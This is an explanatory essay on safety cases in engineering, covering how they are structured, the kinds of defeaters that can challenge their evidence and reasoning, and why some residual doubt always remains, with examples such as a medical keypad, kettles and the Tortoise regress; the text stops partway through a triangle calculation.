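# Residual doubt and unidentified failure modes in safety arguments

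## What a safety argument is and what it means to doubt one

A safety argument is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers usually call it a safety case, though some keep that name for the document that contains the argument. The system may be an aircraft, a railway signalling scheme, a nuclear reactor's shutdown software or a set of operating procedures. Developers and operators write the argument, usually for a regulator who must decide whether the system may run.

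The practice spread after a series of accidents. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) cites the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash, both in 1988. The companies involved were not ignorant of safety and had standards to follow, but in Kelly's diagnosis, their designers and operators had failed to show that they had considered safety systematically and thoroughly. Until then, regulators had mostly issued prescriptive rules, such as construction codes, and operators claimed safety by complying with them. The standards that followed required operators to argue that their systems were safe. By the early 2000s, engineers had written such arguments for the Eurofighter's avionics, the control systems of Rolls-Royce Trent engines and the extension of London's Jubilee Line.

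The definition includes the word "acceptably" because nobody can achieve absolute safety. The argument has to show that the system is safe enough by some standard of tolerable risk. It also has to specify a use and an environment, since almost anything is dangerous if misused. Kelly's example is an ordinary house brick, which nobody can argue is safe without first specifying how people will use it.

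### The parts, and the part that usually goes missing

The top claim of a safety argument is the statement that the rest of the argument has to establish, such as "the system is safe to operate". Subclaims support the top claim and may have subclaims of their own, and the lowest claims rest on evidence such as test results, analyses, inspection records and experience in service. The context fixes what the claims are about, for instance which version of the system they cover, for how many years, and which threats (sabotage, say) they exclude. An inference rule is the general statement that justifies a step from evidence or subclaims to the claim above.

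Safety arguments tend to include plenty of evidence but few of the inference rules that connect it to their conclusions. Kelly, who had reviewed a number of safety cases, observed that a document can be called the Safety Case without making a safety case. He complained of documents with hundreds of pages of failure analysis and almost no explanation of how it bore on safety, so that readers had to guess at the argument.

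A small example shows how an argument can omit a rule. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012), a report from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a skeletal argument with the top claim "The system is safe". Two subclaims support it: "Hazard A has been eliminated" and "Hazard B has been eliminated". Two items of evidence support the first subclaim and one supports the second. The argument sounds reasonable to a reader who goes down the diagram saying "because" at each arrow.

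The diagram doesn't state the rule that links the two subclaims to the top claim. Goodenough and colleagues state it roughly as "If all hazards have been eliminated, a system is safe." The subclaims cover only hazards A and B, so the rule supports the top claim only if there are no other hazards. The diagram doesn't state this either, so a reader who fills in the rule without noticing also assumes that the list of hazards is complete.

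A year later, in *Eliminative Induction*, the same three researchers, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, worded such a rule differently. Their example is a keypad on which a nurse or doctor might enter settings into a medical device. They list three design errors that could cause wrong entries: a finger may press two keys at once, the markings may be ambiguous, or one press may register twice. Their rule is that if the designers have mitigated all *identified* keypad design errors, then they have mitigated the entry errors that the keypad's design can cause. The word "identified" makes the rule fit the subclaims but also weakens it. The doubt moves from the premises to the rule without being reduced, because a fourth design error that nobody thought of would leave the premise true and the conclusion in doubt.

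Many engineers draw their arguments in the Goal Structuring Notation, a set of box shapes and arrows that researchers at the University of York began to develop in the early 1990s. The notation has its own names for the parts of an argument.

| Part of the argument | Name in the notation | In the two-hazard example |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Top goal | "The system is safe" |
| Subclaim | Goal | The elimination of hazard A; the elimination of hazard B |
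| Evidence | Solution (a reference to the evidence) | Two items for A, one for B |
| Inference rule | Strategy (a short description of the step, optional) | Unsaid |
| Context | Context | None given |
| Statement taken as true without support | Assumption | None given |

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) uses nearly the same example to introduce its symbols. A strategy box labelled "Argument by appeal to elimination of all hazards" is attached to an assumption that all credible hazards have been identified. Here the missing statement is written down, so a reviewer can challenge it. But the standard defines an assumption as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement, so putting it in an oval on the diagram gives no reason to believe it.

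### Hazards and failure modes

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. A failure mode is a particular way a part, a person or the whole system can fail to do what is needed. People confuse the two, but an electric kettle illustrates the difference.

One hazard of a kettle is that the element is on with no water over it, which can start a fire. This usually takes two failures: somebody switches the kettle on empty, and the safety cut-out sticks. Other failure modes lead to no hazard. If the element burns out, the kettle just stops heating water. A kettle can also be hazardous when nothing in it has failed, for example when it has just boiled and a small child is reaching for the flex hanging over the edge of the worktop.

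An industrial argument usually has to connect the two lists. Kelly's example is the control system of a press, a machine that can crush an operator's hands. The hazard is that the press closes when nobody intended it to. One subclaim in his diagram is that, after a certain point in the press's stroke, only component failure can cause this. His evidence is a fault tree (a diagram that works backwards from a hazard to the combinations of failures that could produce it) and tests aimed at that hazard. If the subclaim is true, nothing else, such as a mistake in the control logic, can make the press close unintentionally after that point.

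In the two-hazard example, "Hazard A has been eliminated" is a claim about every failure mode that could lead to hazard A. An engineer may have a complete list of hazards and still have missed one of those failure modes. The argument can therefore be incomplete at two levels, by omitting a hazard under the top claim or a failure mode under any subclaim.

### Reasoning that a new fact can overturn

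In a deductive argument, the premises guarantee the conclusion. If all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, then Socrates is mortal, and no later discovery can change that while the premises stand. Most safety arguments are what philosophers call defeasible, meaning that the premises give good reason to accept the conclusion but could all be true while the conclusion is false. In the standard example, we conclude that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird and birds generally fly, but then we learn that Tweety is a penguin.

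Goodenough and colleagues write the form of such a step as follows, with E for the evidence and C for the claim:

> if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …

For example, E could be a set of successful tests and C the claim that hazard A cannot arise. R might be that the engineers tested last year's version of the system. S might be that their method of telling a pass from a fail was wrong, and T that they ran every test in a warm laboratory although the system will work outdoors in winter. R, S and T are defeaters, possibilities that, if true, would give reason to withdraw a claim or stop relying on its support. A defeater can attack the claim, the evidence or the inference rule. Each is specific enough to check, which makes it more useful than a general feeling of unease.

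Goodenough and colleagues insist on the three dots at the end of the form, which show that the list of exceptions is open. If the list ended at T, an engineer could move the exceptions into the premises, "if E, and not R, and not S, and not T, then C", and the step would be deductive. Enough work would then settle the matter for good. Because the list is open, an engineer who has ruled out R, S and T can say only that no *known* reason for doubt remains. Goodenough and colleagues compare this to hazard analysis, which is also unlikely to find everything because the environment changes and people use systems in ways that no designer imagined.

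Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, require every reasoning step in a safety argument to be deductive. They hold that if the subclaims merely "strongly suggest" the claim above them, the step is either fallacious or missing a subclaim. For an argument that goes hazard by hazard, they would add a "side-claim" that the developers have identified all the hazards and considered them both singly and in combination. Evidence that a competent team diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis might support this side-claim.

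This is an improvement because somebody now has to defend the claim missing from the two-hazard diagram. The list of hazards may still be incomplete, though, since even a diligent search can miss some. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this. They describe the premises of their arguments as reasonable or plausible rather than certain, and they ask that all credible objections be answered so thoroughly that no remaining objection could change the decision. The two camps disagree less about whether doubt remains than about whether it belongs in the rule or in a premise.

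### Is the claim true, or is the belief justified?

Someone who doubts a safety argument may be asking how likely its top claim is to be true, or how well justified anyone is in believing it. The answers can differ. A system may be safe even though the argument for it relies on tests of the wrong version, and a careful argument may reach a false conclusion because of something nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

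Goodenough and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program made of four blocks of code. They ask whether any block contains an "egregious" error, meaning one that makes the program fail every time the block runs. If each block has a one in a thousand chance of such an error, the probability that the program has none is 0.999⁴, or about 0.996, before any testing. A successful test that runs three of the four blocks raises this probability only to 0.999, but it reduces the number of ways the claim "the program has no egregious errors" could be false from four to one. Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence by that reduction, and they say this measure has little or nothing to do with the probability that the claim is true.

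That seems too strong. A reviewer may ask what justifies the figure of one in a thousand, which presumably comes from experience with similar code. Conversely, an engineer who rules out a real way of being wrong normally becomes less likely to be wrong. Goodenough and colleagues also grant that people want to know how likely a top claim is to be true. They propose putting the number inside the claim ("The system is safe with 99.99% probability") and then looking for reasons to doubt the resulting claim.

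The rival view treats confidence as a probability. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) separate uncertainty in the world from uncertainty in the assessment. For example, an assessor might be 99% sure that a protection system fails on fewer than one in a thousand of the occasions when the plant needs it. Bloomfield and colleagues treat the 99% as the assessor's degree of belief in this claim about the world. They add that evidence will rarely be enough to make the assessor certain.

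A worked case in Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, shows how the question of justification comes back inside the probability. If a protection system gets through 4,603 test demands without a failure, an assessor can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand demands. This holds on the assumption that the test demands are independent of one another and truly representative of real operation. Suppose that the assessor is only 99% sure of that assumption and, to be cautious, counts the claim as false wherever the assumption is false. Then

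P(claim false, given the tests) ≤ 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 ≈ 0.02

and the doubt has about doubled. More failure-free testing shrinks the first term. The second term stays where it is however long the testing goes on, because it measures doubt about whether these were the right tests.

### How doubt became a subject of study

The vocabulary used to describe safety arguments predates their use in engineering. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin objected that formal logic misrepresents how people argue in practice. He described an argument as data offered for a claim, with a warrant (the rule for inferring the claim from the data) that may itself need defending, a qualifier such as "presumably", and a rebuttal, which gives the conditions under which the claim would fail. *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (McDermid, 2014) applies this scheme to aviation software.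 The claim is that testing shows the software meets its safety requirements, and one qualification is that no run-time errors occur. Engineers can address that qualification with code reviews or an analysis tool, but the argument then depends on the reviewers' competence or the tool's soundness.

Toulmin's work heavily influenced the Goal Structuring Notation, which Kelly described in full in his 1998 doctoral thesis. The core notation has symbols for claims, evidence, context and assumptions, but none for Toulmin's rebuttal. The community standard added a way to record challenges to an argument only in its third version, in 2021.

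Research on how much confidence a safety argument deserves goes back at least to Bloomfield and Littlewood's *Multi-Legged Arguments* (2003), which discussed what makes an argument more or less convincing but, as Goodenough and colleagues note, offered no way to measure it. The safety case for the protection software at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant already used two separate lines of argument, but there was no theory for working out how much the second one added. In 2011 Wassyng and colleagues called the lack of a repeatable way to assess confidence perhaps the most important open problem with safety cases. That same year, Hawkins and colleagues proposed writing a separate confidence argument alongside the safety argument, so that the uncertainties would not get lost in the main text. The Software Engineering Institute's 2012 report built on that proposal. It took the idea of a defeater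 from the philosopher John Pollock and others, along with a way to sort doubts by the part of the argument they attack.

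## Doubts about the system, the evidence and the reasoning

Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes two kinds of defeater. One is a rebutting defeater, which is a reason for denying a conclusion. For example, someone who has seen many swans, all white, concludes that all swans are white. A black swan in Australia is a rebutting defeater for that conclusion.

Suppose that nobody has seen a black swan, but an ornithologist named Herbert says that not all swans are white. Simon, whom we trust, then tells us that Herbert is incompetent. We lose our reason for believing Herbert, but we have no reason to doubt that he said it or to think that it is false, since even an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. Pollock calls Simon's remark an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to think that, in the circumstances, the premises could be true and the conclusion false.

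If one reliable witness says it is raining outside and another says it isn't, each statement rebuts the other, and Pollock advises believing neither until we learn more. Undercutting, by contrast, works in only one direction. Simon's remark is a reason to stop relying on what Herbert says about swans, but what Herbert says is no reason to doubt Simon.

In *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*, Prakken treats an argument as a tree of inferences that starts from premises, so a critic can attack a conclusion, an inference or a premise. The third kind of attack, on a premise, leads to undermining defeat. In a safety argument, the premises at the bottom of the tree are the evidence.

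### Harry from Bermuda

Goodenough and colleagues illustrate all three kinds of doubt with an argument adapted from Toulmin: "Harry was born in Bermuda, so Harry is a British citizen." The evidence is Harry's birthplace, and the inference rule is that everyone born in Bermuda is a British citizen.

| Kind of defeater | Example | What it makes false | Is Harry British? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | Harry renounced his British citizenship | The claim | No |
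| Undermining | Harry was born in London | The evidence | Still open |
| Undercutting | Both of Harry's parents were aliens, not legally settled in Bermuda, when he was born | The inference rule | Still open |

The undercutting defeater needs the most care because it breaks the argument's rule without always making the claim false. Suppose Harry was born in Bermuda, but his parents were citizens of the United States only and had not legally settled in Bermuda. A child born there to such parents is not a British citizen by birth alone, so Harry's birthplace no longer shows that he is British. But he may have moved to the United Kingdom later, lived there long enough to apply for citizenship, and received it. The original argument would still be a bad one, because he would be British for a reason unrelated to his birthplace.

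Goodenough and colleagues define a rebutting defeater as a condition under which the claim is necessarily false, which is stricter than Pollock's definition of it as any reason to deny the conclusion, even one that may turn out to be mistaken. Suppose the claim is that Harry is a citizen, and a neighbour mentions that he gave up his citizenship. The remark is a rebutting defeater in Pollock's sense. In the stricter sense, the defeater is the renunciation itself, and the remark is only evidence of it. The stricter sense suits safety work, where a team writes down ways a claim could be false before anyone has evidence that any of them is real.

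### The keypad, step by step

In their 2013 paper, Goodenough and colleagues apply the three kinds of doubt to the keypad of a medical device. They draw a confidence map, a diagram that shows the doubts about an argument next to its claims, inference rules and evidence. An ordinary safety diagram shows only which evidence supports which claim, so a reader cannot tell why the team gathered that evidence or what could be wrong with it.

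One of the three design errors they listed was that users might read the key markings differently. To rule this out, the team must support the claim "Keypad markings are unambiguous". Goodenough and colleagues build the map for this claim as follows.

1. They ask what would show the claim to be false, and find two possibilities. Experts reviewing the design might find an ambiguous marking, or people trying out the keypad might make errors because they misread one. These are rebutting defeaters.
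2. They bring evidence against each possibility: a design review that found no ambiguities, and logs that contain no user errors.
3. They write out the rule behind each step. One rule is that if a review reveals no ambiguities, the markings are unambiguous. The other is that if nobody observed any user errors, the markings are unambiguous.
4. They ask how the evidence could be wrong, which gives the undermining defeaters.
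5. They ask when each rule could fail although the evidence is right, which gives the undercutting defeaters.

The last two steps produce six doubts.

| Doubt | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The experts reviewed a design that is not the current one | Undermining | Eliminated |
| The review process was deficient | Undercutting | Eliminated |
| The logs are inaccurate | Undermining | Eliminated |
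| There were too few trials to meet every situation that would expose an ambiguity | Undercutting | Eliminated |
| The users in the trials were atypical | Undercutting | Open |
| The conditions of use in the trials were atypical | Undercutting | Open |

The map contains eight defeaters, but Goodenough and colleagues leave out the two rebutting ones when they count, because more specific doubts have replaced them. For example, "The review might find an ambiguity" has become two questions about whether the experts reviewed the right design and whether they reviewed it properly, so counting the general doubt as well would count it twice. Four of the remaining six defeaters are eliminated, which they write as 4|6.

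The example is only a sketch. It gives a reason for just one of the four eliminations, which is that the reviewers followed accepted practice for such reviews. Someone could doubt that too, but Goodenough and colleagues stop where they think no further doubt is credible.

To illustrate the open doubts, suppose every trial user was a young engineer from the manufacturer, working in a quiet, well-lit office. The logs could be accurate and record no errors by users, yet a tired nurse on a dim ward might still misread a key. But nobody has found a key that anyone misreads, and the markings could be perfectly clear even if both open doubts were justified.

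### An argument can fail when the system is safe

In a safety argument, too, a doubt about the reasoning concerns only what the evidence shows, so it is not evidence that the system is dangerous.

In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) give rules for assessing an argument in which each claim can be true, false or unsupported. If someone attaches a doubt to a claim and then confirms the doubt, the claim normally becomes unsupported rather than false, and every claim that depends on it becomes unsupported too.

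To call it false would usually be a fallacy, which logicians call denying the antecedent. Suppose that if a kettle's safety cut-out works, the kettle will not start a fire. We then discover that the cut-out is stuck. It doesn't follow that the kettle will start a fire, since its owner may never switch it on empty. We have lost our reason for thinking the kettle safe, and we haven't yet gained a reason for thinking it dangerous. (Finding the cut-out stuck may well worry us, but that is because of what else we know about kettles.)

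Bloomfield and colleagues work through an example in which an electrician has installed a new light. The top claim is that the light is OK. Three subclaims support it, one each for the bulb, the switch and the wiring being OK, and a side-claim is that there is nothing else to consider. A critic objects that the three subclaims are not enough, because each part might work now but fail soon. The bulb is a long-lasting LED, which answers the objection for the bulb, but nobody has checked how long the switch or the wiring will last. The objection therefore remains unresolved, which leaves the side-claim and the top claim unsupported. The light may still be in perfect order, but the argument has a gap, which the electrician can fill by adding a second branch about whether the light will keep working.

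Bloomfield and colleagues point out in a footnote that the meaning of "unsupported" depends on the wording of the top claim. If the claim is "the system is safe", "unsupported" means that more work is needed, but if the claim is "the argument establishes that the system is safe", it amounts to "false". A regulator usually has to decide on something like the second claim, and so may be right to refuse permission for a system that is in fact safe. Without the argument, the regulator knows only what people generally know about systems of that sort, which gives little assurance about a new reactor design.

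If sound tests reveal failures of the kind that a claim excludes, Bloomfield and colleagues call the result counter-evidence and assess the claim as false. A reviewer who reports only that "the safety case has problems" leaves out the most important information, which is whether those problems are counter-evidence.

### What each kind of doubt calls for

When a rebutting defeater turns out to be true, either the system or the claim has to change. Suppose tests show that a system occasionally fails in the cold. According to Goodenough and colleagues, the engineers can either make it work in the cold or tell users not to run it below freezing and restrict the claim to match. Bloomfield and colleagues also mention changing the system by adding a monitor that detects the hazardous condition during operation and masks it.

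Before doing any of this, the team should check that the failure happened. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, lists this check among the possible responses, since a reported error is sometimes not an error. If the report turns out to be wrong, the team has undermined the counter-evidence, and the original claim stands. Goodenough also allows a team to accept the counter-evidence and have less confidence in the claim.

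His main example shows why doubts about evidence and doubts about reasoning need different work. The claim is that a system is acceptably reliable, meaning it fails on fewer than one in a thousand demands. The evidence is that static analysis, in which a tool examines the program's code without running it, found no coding errors.

The evidence may be wrong for several reasons. The static analysis tool may miss errors it should catch, or somebody may have used it incorrectly. Someone reviewing its list of possible errors may have overlooked a real one, or the team may not have run the tool on all the code. These doubts are undermining defeaters, and the team can address them by running a better tool more carefully on all the code.

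But this work would not address the undercutting defeater, which is that the system may contain errors of other kinds. Even a perfect static analysis of every line would not detect a timing error, a confusing user interface or a mistake in the requirements. The team needs other evidence, such as tests under realistic timing, or it must narrow its claim to the absence of errors that static analysis can detect.

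A team can also respond to an undercutting defeater by changing the system, but this usually wastes effort. If the keypad's trial users were atypical, a team that redesigned the keypad would still have to find typical users, and would also have to repeat the design review.

A mistaken doubt does not permanently weaken an argument. On Pollock's account, an argument recovers its force when its defeater is itself defeated. In his example, Herbert's report that not all swans are white defeats the belief that they all are, but Simon's remark that Herbert is incompetent restores it. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest keeping a refuted doubt in the safety argument as a comment, so that a later reviewer with the same worry can see the answer.

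### Hard cases

**Tests that passed but were unrepresentative.** Suppose a system passes all 5,000 of a team's tests, but the tests left out conditions that matter in real use. The type of doubt this raises depends on how the evidence is stated, and Goodenough has examples of both types. If the evidence is "the system passed 5,000 tests chosen at random from the conditions of real use", it is false, and the doubt is an undermining one. If the evidence is only "the system passed 5,000 tests", it is true but doesn't justify concluding that the system works, so the doubt is an undercutting one. The open doubts about the keypad's trial users are also undercutting. Whichever type the doubt is, the team must draw a better sample or limit the claim to the conditions it tested.

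Doubt can also weaken evidence without making it worthless. In *Undercutting Defeat*, the philosopher Matthew McGrath counts both a reduction in support and its complete loss as defeat. Five thousand tests in warm weather are still some evidence about a system that will sometimes run in the cold.

**Evidence from an older version.** The 2012 report classifies "the test results are not for the current system" as an undermining defeater. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a manifesto for stricter safety arguments, classifies a very similar doubt as undercutting. In its example, a team has thoroughly checked its test oracle, the means it uses to tell a pass from a fail, but against the previous version of the system.

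Bloomfield and Rushby ask how much more likely this evidence would be if the oracle were sound than if it were not. One measure they use, with *e* for the evidence and *c* for the claim, is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

If a sound oracle would pass the old checks with probability 0.9 and an unsound one with probability 0.1, the measure is 0.8, which is strong support. If both would pass with probability 0.9, the measure is zero, and the evidence does not distinguish a sound oracle from an unsound one. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the requirements have changed "a little" since the previous version, and the old checks provide no information about how the oracle handles the changed requirements. They conclude that, without further information, the measure is zero and the evidence has no value.

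That seems too harsh. An oracle that was bad at judging the *unchanged* requirements would probably have failed the old checks, so passing them does rule out some ways of being unsound. But they are right to ask, and whether we call the doubt undermining or undercutting, someone has to find out what changed between the versions and repeat the checks that the change affects.

In another example in the manifesto, a team concludes that a system is reliable from a test report with the result "Passed N tests". Suppose the system is reliable and did pass N tests. The claim and the evidence are both true, so there is nothing to rebut or undermine. The step from the evidence to the claim is still bad, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way don't count against it.

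Only an undercutting defeater describes this fault, and a search for failures in the system would not find it. Bloomfield and Rushby repair the argument by requiring the evidence to show "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures". If the test records confirm this, the same tests now support the claim. If the records contain failures, the team's doubt about the reasoning has led it to a doubt about the system.

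### Whether the labels matter

The objection that these kinds shade into one another is largely correct. Pollock notes that people can state the same reason briefly or in full. Our reason for thinking that not all swans are white may be just that Herbert said so, or we may add that Herbert is an ornithologist and that ornithologists are reliable about birds. If we also add the premise "Herbert is competent", Simon's remark contradicts a premise, so the undercutting defeater becomes an undermining one. The side-claims that Bloomfield and Rushby ask for likewise turn undercutting defeaters in a safety argument into undermining ones.

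It is also not always clear what counts as a rebutting defeater. In the static analysis example, Goodenough classes "there are statically detectable coding errors" as a rebutting defeater of the claim that the system is acceptably reliable. But a coding error that causes one failure in a million demands leaves the system well within the limit of one in a thousand. Such an error doesn't rebut the claim under the strict 2012 definition, which requires the claim to be false.

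The 2020 manifesto uses only two kinds of defeater. It uses "rebutting" for evidence that contradicts a claim and "undercutting" for evidence that is inadequate to support it, either because there is too little evidence or because there is a gap between the evidence and the claim. This choice makes very little difference, because undermining and undercutting defeaters both leave open whether the system is safe, and a team that knows exactly what is wrong with its tests will know what to do next whichever term it uses.

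The three labels are more useful for finding doubts than for classifying them. A reviewer who uses them looks for counterexamples to each claim, faults in each piece of evidence and exceptions to each rule, including rules not stated in the diagram. BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, used this approach for a certification in 2018, after several years of preparing its safety arguments in other ways. The company valued being able to doubt the structure of an argument as well as its evidence, and thought the result was more honest. This is the company's opinion of its own work, but it fits the keypad example, where both unresolved doubts were about a rule.

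In later work on Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and colleagues draw a more consequential distinction, between exploratory and exact defeaters. An exploratory defeater is a doubt about any part of an argument, and it may be as vague as "I think there's something missing here". An exact defeater is the precise negation of a claim. It suits people who prefer to argue by elimination, who put forward "the light is not OK" and then refute every reason it might not be OK.

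Undermining, undercutting and most rebutting defeaters are therefore exploratory. "Harry is not a British citizen" is exact, but "Harry renounced his citizenship" is exploratory, because showing that he never renounced it doesn't show that he was ever a citizen.

When a team refutes an exploratory defeater, the argument returns to its previous strength, but when it refutes an exact defeater, the claim that the defeater negates counts as true. In the software that Bloomfield and colleagues describe, a person has to mark a defeater as exact, because the program cannot judge whether one English sentence negates another. Suppose someone wrongly marks "the tests left out cold weather" as the exact negation of "the system is safe". The system would then count as unsafe if the tests did leave out cold weather, and as safe if the team proved that they covered it, though nobody would have shown either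 conclusion.

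## Why some doubt always remains

When a team answers a doubt about a safety argument, the answer is itself a small argument, and someone can doubt that too. Goodenough and colleagues remarked in their 2013 paper that most people find this disturbing when they first meet it. It leads to a general argument that no team can remove every doubt:

1. To eliminate a doubt, a team needs evidence, and an inference rule that leads from the evidence to the conclusion that the doubt is unfounded.
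2. The evidence could be wrong, and the rule could have exceptions.
3. The team can investigate those possibilities, but only by finding more evidence and relying on more rules.
4. The team has limited time and money.
5. So when the team stops work, it is relying on something that could be wrong in a way nobody has examined.

The conclusion follows as long as the team doesn't reason in a circle. The program with four blocks of code, from the 2012 report by Goodenough and colleagues, shows how the steps work. A successful test ran three of the blocks, but the report lists three ways this evidence could be wrong. The team's way of telling a pass from a fail may be unsound, the results may belong to another version of the program, or the test may not have run the blocks the team thinks it ran. To rule out the last, the team needs a tool that records which blocks run. That tool may have a fault,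 so somebody has to test it too.

Some inference rules have no exceptions. One rule in the example is that if every block has run successfully at least once, no block contains an egregious error. This is true by definition, because an egregious error is one that makes the program fail every time its block runs. The next rule is that if no block contains an egregious error, neither does the program. This rule fails if the team overlooked a block when it divided up the program. An argument about a real system has to include facts about the system, not just definitions, and the team needs evidence for those facts.

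Some doubt remains if even one possibility is unexamined when a team stops checking, and a team with ten times the budget would only reach that point later. This holds even if the number of doubts doesn't grow with every round of checking. For example, one audit of how a team labels its versions could settle whether thousands of test results came from the wrong version.

### An ancient regress

Greek sceptics used a similar argument about two thousand years ago. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, Sextus Empiricus lists five "modes", or ways of bringing people to suspend judgement, three of which concern proof. If someone offers a proof, the sceptic asks for a proof of that, and so on without end. If the person stops and assumes something, the sceptic objects that it is only an assumption. If the person falls back on the original claim, the reasoning is circular. *Agrippan Pyrrhonism and the Challenge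 of Disagreement* points out that these three modes work only in combination, since each rules out a way of avoiding the others.

A team making a safety argument may keep producing evidence until the money runs out, or it may write its last claim down as an assumption. It may also argue in a circle, trusting a monitoring tool because of some tests and trusting those tests because of what the tool recorded.

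Sextus argued that if assuming things helps to prove anything, we might as well assume what we set out to prove. In a safety argument, that would mean assuming that the system is safe. This is a good objection to an assumption as contentious as the top claim, but a weak one to an assumption such as "the laboratory clock keeps good time", which is much easier to believe and which anyone can check in five minutes.

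The sceptics concluded that we should suspend judgement about everything. To reach this conclusion, they also had to assume that a chain of reasons justifies nothing if it stops at something unproved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* describes several ways to resist their conclusion. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs need no support from other beliefs. For example, looking at a dial in good light may be enough to justify believing that the needle points to 7. Coherentists hold that beliefs justify one another by fitting together, much as a design review, a set of user logs and a static analysis might all support the same conclusion.

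A well-known difficulty for coherentism is that beliefs can fit together and still be false. Suppose that a person who is reading and a person who is swimming exchange all their beliefs. Each set of beliefs is as coherent as before, but the reader now believes that she is swimming. Similarly, if a clerk filed one reactor's safety argument under another reactor's name, the argument would be just as coherent, and someone would have to look at the reactor to discover the mistake.

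If either reply succeeds, the sceptics are wrong to say that nothing is justified. But neither reply defeats the engineers' argument, because a foundationalist can agree that people sometimes misread dials.

### The Tortoise and the inference rule

So far the regress has mostly concerned evidence. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), produced one from the inference rule alone. His Tortoise accepts two premises taken from Euclid:

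- (A) If two things each equal a third, they equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle each equal a third line.

The conclusion, Z, is that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B but asks Achilles to make it accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept the rule that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, provided he writes it in his notebook as another premise, C. The Tortoise then asks why it should accept Z, given A, B and C. Achilles needs another rule for that, which becomes D, and so on. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

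Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in their introduction to Carroll's dialogue, report that nobody responded to it in his lifetime, though philosophers now regard it as a classic. Many draw the lesson that an inference rule is not another premise. Achilles makes his mistake when he agrees to write the rule down as one. Anyone who accepts the premises has to draw the conclusion at some point, and adding more premises can't replace that step.

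Bloomfield and Rushby add side-claims to make each step of a safety argument deductive. They point out that a side-claim is logically another premise, so that if the side-claim and the subclaims are all true, the claim above them is true too. Someone like Lewis Carroll's Tortoise could still ask why anyone should accept that inference. Bloomfield and Rushby respond by asking developers to explain each step in ordinary prose and letting human readers judge whether the explanation is convincing, rather than by adding yet another premise. Their software treats every step as sound until somebody objects.

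Unlike the rule of logic that the Tortoise doubts, a rule such as "if a review finds no ambiguities, the keypad markings are unambiguous" has exceptions, so it is worth writing down once to look for them. The team might then amend it to "if a review finds no ambiguities, and the review was thorough enough to find any that exist, the markings are unambiguous." Adding more rules after that would be as pointless as the later pages of Achilles's notebook. The remaining doubt is about how thorough the reviewers were, and only evidence about them can settle it.

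### Models and changes

Even if the regress ended, doubt would remain for two other reasons. One is that engineers reason about a description of a system and its surroundings, and the description can differ from the real thing. McDermid separates doubts about whether software meets its requirements from doubts about the requirements themselves, which arise because our understanding of the physical world is limited. He asks, for example, whether we know how a radar's range varies with weather or volcanic particles. If nobody knows what volcanic ash does to the signal, the software may process it as required and still miss an aircraft.

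McDermid concludes that only testing can check our understanding of the real world, including the people who operate the system. That is right, but a test in clear air doesn't check our understanding of volcanic ash, so someone has to think of ash before testing can help.

The other reason is that things change after the team finishes writing the safety argument. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, bases confidence on justified beliefs about a system and its environment, and beliefs about the environment can become false while the system stays the same. Suppose the safety argument for a railway crossing relies on a count showing that very few people cross on foot. Five years later, a school opens on the far side of the line. The count was accurate and the reasoning was good, but the crossing may no longer be safe. More careful work at the time would not have helped, because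 the school was not there yet.

Some systems also change themselves. In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert writes that developers need to assure critical systems during operation as well as before it, and that this need grows as the systems rely more on artificial intelligence and adaptation. Continued checking shortens the time an argument is out of date but can't reduce it to zero, because someone has to notice a change before responding to it.

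### What a proof removes and what it leaves

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets a formal specification, which states in mathematical language what the program must do. If the proof is correct, its conclusion holds without exception, so a proof might seem to stop the regress.

Such a proof removes real doubts because it covers every possible input, including those a team hasn't tested. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, and a machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need almost 600 years to get through them.

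Bloomfield and Rushby quote Cliff Jones, a computer scientist who helped to create an early method for writing formal specifications. Jones wrote that the most anyone can prove, even in theory, is that a program satisfies its specification. Whether the specification does anything useful is "not susceptible to mathematical argument". For example, suppose a programmer proves that a kettle's software will switch off the element when the water reaches 100 °C. In Quito, high in the Andes, water boils at about 90 °C, so the kettle boils dry even though the proof is correct and the program satisfies its specification.

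*Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World* (Goodenough and Weinstock, 2015) identifies possible doubts about proofs, as the keypad example does for tests. To show that a system has some property, a team builds a model of the system, restates the property in the model's terms, and proves the restated version. The team still has to infer that the real system has the original property. The proof could contain an error, the model could represent the system poorly, or the restated property could differ from the one that matters.

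Their simplest example is a physical triangle whose sides of length 3 and 4 meet at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the third side of an ideal triangle like this is exactly 5. The claim about the physical triangle is that its third side is within 0.02 of 5, with 99% confidence. Measurements show that the two short sides are within 0.02 of 3 and 4, and that the angle is within one degree of 90, each with 99% confidence. For short sides A and B and an angle θ between them, the length of the third side is

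C = √(A² + B² − 2AB cos θ)

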